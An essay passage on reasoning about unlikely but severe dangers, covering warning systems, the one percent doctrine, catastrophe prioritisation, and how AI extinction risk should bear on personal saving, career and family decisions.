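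Too many false alarms can also lead people to stop obeying warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, adjusts the cost-loss model to account for this. Issuing warnings at a lower probability covers more disasters, but it may save fewer people if half of the public then stays at home. A forecaster may therefore reasonably warn less often than the unadjusted cost-loss rule implies.

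There is little evidence about what real warnings are worth. Van Houtven found 66 studies of the benefits of flood warnings, published between 1970 and 2023, but only 15 used this kind of analysis, and most of those did not express the benefits in money. Governments don't seem to wait for such studies before funding warning systems. Klafft and Meissen (2011), in *Assessing the Economic Value of Early Warning Systems*, observe that spending on these systems tends to jump after a disaster and that governments often cut it in the quiet years that follow. A neglected system may not work when the next flood comes.

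### Where the next hour should go

How much effort a danger deserves depends on what the next hour or pound would achieve, not just on how probable the danger is. Suppose a householder has a 40 percent chance of a £10,000 bill for a subsiding wall, and another hour of reading about subsidence would lower that chance by a tenth of a percentage point. That hour is worth £10. The same householder has a 2 percent chance of a £10,000 kitchen fire, and an hour spent cleaning the grease out of the extractor fan would halve that chance. The hour of cleaning is worth £100, even though the fire is a twentieth as likely as the bill, but a second hour on the fan might be worth nothing.

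Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk can even make work to reduce it less valuable, if the people saved will soon face the same danger again.

How much effort a less likely disaster deserves also depends on how soon people must decide what to do. A town that needs 36 hours to evacuate must decide 36 hours before a hurricane arrives, when the forecast is still poor. If widening the road out cuts that to 24 hours, officials get 12 more hours of forecasts before deciding. The wider road may be a good investment even if the next storm will probably miss.

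Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people who want to prevent human extinction should, other things being equal, prefer to work on dangers that might come early. This is because nobody knows when each danger will arrive, each extra worker tends to achieve less than the one before, and more people will probably work on the later dangers. For example, a danger might have a 10 percent chance of arriving soon, when only ten people have worked on it, and a 90 percent chance of arriving later, when a thousand have. If an extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number who have already worked on the problem, preparing for the early arrival does about 11 times as much good as preparing for the later one (0.1/10 compared with 0.9/1,000).

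*Allocating risk mitigation across time* applies this to AI and suggests that people may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon. These scenarios are relatively unlikely, but there will be no time to address them later. The conclusion depends on whether anything useful can be done quickly. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) thinks that early work should focus more on choosing a direction, improving one's abilities and bringing in more people, and that research on specific dangers is often better left until they are closer and easier to see.

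If people can undo a harm, they can safely learn about it from experience. A restaurant can try a cheaper fish supplier and go back to the old one after a few complaints. It can't undo a fatal allergic reaction, so it has to check for that danger beforehand. Precautions can be irreversible too. A family that demolishes its house to avoid a flood can't reverse that decision when a better forecast arrives, whereas it could return a rented pump.

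### The one percent doctrine

People can also give an unlikely danger far too much weight. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists. The journalist Ron Suskind quotes Cheney's reply in his book *The One Percent Doctrine*. If there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was "not about our analysis".

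The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* reports that earlier in the briefing, Cheney had asked for a different way of thinking about "a low probability, high impact event". He was right not to ignore such an event. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1 percent chance of it is 1,000 expected deaths, which justifies a large and urgent investigation. But Cheney treated 1 percent as certainty, which multiplies the expected loss by 100. This is the reverse of step 2 of the "most likely fine" argument, in which the traveller rounded a probability of 0.1 down to 0.

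The doctrine says too little about the downsides of the response, a criticism Cass Sunstein made and Jeremy Waldron discussed in the London Review of Books in 2008. Sunstein uses the term "substitute risks" for dangers that a precaution creates or increases. City Journal's example is that closing America's borders because a cargo ship might be carrying a nuclear weapon could itself cause thousands of deaths by making the world poorer. Waldron's main example is the invasion of Iraq. It removed the chance that Saddam Hussein would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction, which he turned out not to have, but it led to the deaths of tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis.

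The doctrine can also require opposite actions. If an invasion has at least a 1 percent chance of starting a much larger war, a consistent follower must treat the weapons as certain and invade, but must also treat the larger war as certain and not invade. The only way to decide is to compare how likely the two dangers are and how much harm each would do.

In *Who's Counting*, the mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006) imagines a man in a bar who gets a hard stare from a stranger, decides there is at least a 1 percent chance the stranger will shoot him, and shoots first. Paulos does not object to acting on small probabilities, noting that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases they have much less than a 1 percent chance of catching. But vaccines are cheap and fairly safe, while military action is terrible and irrevocable, and somebody will always be able to find a threat that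 seems to meet the 1 percent standard.

Acting regardless of the analysis also makes warnings worthless. The firm would pay up to £8 for a warning because it could change what the firm did, but would pay nothing if it were going to buy the precaution anyway. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) suggests that the doctrine may have appealed to officials because it made analysis irrelevant. The Bush administration plainly did not treat every 1 percent threat as certain, so on this reading the doctrine was mainly an excuse for ignoring analysis that officials didn't like.

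According to City Journal, Sunstein allows that planning for the worst case can make sense in a few situations, particularly when nobody can know the probability. Even then, people have to consider what the precaution would cost and what new dangers it would bring.

### Too many 1 percent dangers?

One objection to spending much effort on 1 percent dangers is that there are too many of them. People have urgent problems that are 20 or 50 percent likely, and nobody has time to deal with every scenario that might be 1 percent likely.

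It would be strange to ignore all of the worst possible disasters because the list of them is long. If there were 100 independent dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in the next few decades, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent, which would be an emergency. If there are only three or four such dangers, people have time to study them all.

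The reply depends on the dangers being separate. A hundred detailed stories about the same pandemic may have a combined probability of 1 percent, and a long list of possibilities that somebody has only named, like Thorstad's carols, may add up to almost nothing. The reply also works less well for smaller losses. A family might face 100 separate 1 percent chances of losing £200. Its total expected loss would be £200, which is too little to justify spending 100 hours, one on each risk. The family should have some savings, which would cover any of these losses.

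A better version of the objection concerns very expensive precautions. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two catastrophes, each of which will halve people's future consumption unless they prevent it. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and later. With both approaching, people should be willing to give up as much as 40 percent to prevent one, so preventing either passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But paying to prevent both would leave people with only 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 percent, of their present consumption. On the paper's assumptions about how much people value consumption, they do best to prevent one and live through the other.

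Dealing with the most serious catastrophe first isn't always right either. In an example with three catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find that the best plan is to prevent the second and third and accept the first, even though the first would be the best one to prevent if people could prevent only one.

These results apply to projects that are large, individually or together, compared with the whole economy. They don't show that a country can't afford to pay a few hundred people to study each of several 1 percent dangers. The country would also use their research to choose among the expensive projects.

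### Planning and worrying

Planning means deciding what to do, when to do it and what news would change the decision. People who worry often go over the same danger without deciding anything. Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, thinks people find it hard to remember that a danger is both awful and unlikely. "Awful" suggests taking precautions and "unlikely" suggests not worrying, so they tend to focus on one and forget the other. A plan can account for both. For example, someone who has bought a smoke alarm can admit that a fire would be terrible and still go to sleep.

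Some experimental evidence suggests that plans help in this way. In *Consider It Done!* (2011), the psychologists E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister found that people who had been thinking about unfinished goals had more intrusive thoughts about them while reading something unrelated. Making a specific plan removed this effect, although the goals were still unfinished. But these were ordinary personal goals, and a nuclear war may be harder to stop thinking about, because most people can make only a very incomplete plan for it.

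Sandman also argues that fear can make people less likely to act. People who can't bear the fear may deny the danger, as he thinks many did with nuclear war, and those who see nothing useful to do may give up. He writes from long experience advising on risk communication, but the experimental evidence is more encouraging. A 2015 review of fear appeals by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covering more than 200 samples, found that frightening messages generally did change people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something about the danger, but the review found no circumstances in which they backfired. This doesn't show that constant worry is useful, because a single frightening message is different from months of dread.

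People can protect themselves out of habit, without worrying. Sandman thinks most drivers now wear seatbelts because of habit, the law and children who make a fuss, not because they think about the statistics.

### Careers, savings and children

People who take AI risk seriously disagree about how much it should change their own lives. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about 1 in 10. Some people who accept a figure like this say it is far from "we are all doomed" and that most ordinary plans still make sense. Others point out that even a 1 in 30 chance of everyone dying would justify a great deal of work to prevent it. Both can be right, because how much a society should spend on prevention is a separate question from whether a person should save for retirement.

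A 10 percent risk of dying in a disaster before retirement should only slightly reduce how much someone saves. Suppose someone has £100,000 to divide between the present and retirement, earns no interest, and gets logarithmic utility from what they spend in each period. If they were certain to reach retirement, they should save £50,000. With a 10 percent chance that a disaster kills them first, they should save about £47,400, and with a 50 percent chance, about £33,300. Spending everything now makes sense only if they are almost sure they won't reach retirement.

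AI could also change how much savings someone needs without killing anybody. They would need more if it took their job and less if it made everyone rich. It is safer to keep saving, because saving too little could leave them poor for decades, while saving too much would mean going without some holidays.

Whether to change careers depends much more on the person. A computer security specialist with an offer to work on AI safety might do a lot of good by accepting it, while a nurse with no relevant skills might do very little by leaving the hospital, even though the probability of disaster is the same for both. The nurse doesn't have to decide at once. A few weekends of reading or a short course might show whether a larger change was worthwhile, and a leave of absence is easier to reverse than a resignation.

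The decision whether to have children is harder, because it involves someone else's life. People who would go ahead often point out that every child has a substantial chance of eventually dying of cancer, yet parents seldom treat that as a reason not to have one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because cancer mostly kills people who have already had long lives, while a disaster in the next 20 years would kill children. Still, staying childless wouldn't prevent the disaster, and a short life can be happy. It might be reasonable for a couple to have the child they wanted if they give the disaster a 10 percent chance, and to decide against it if they give it 80 percent. They can wait for better evidence only while they can still have children.
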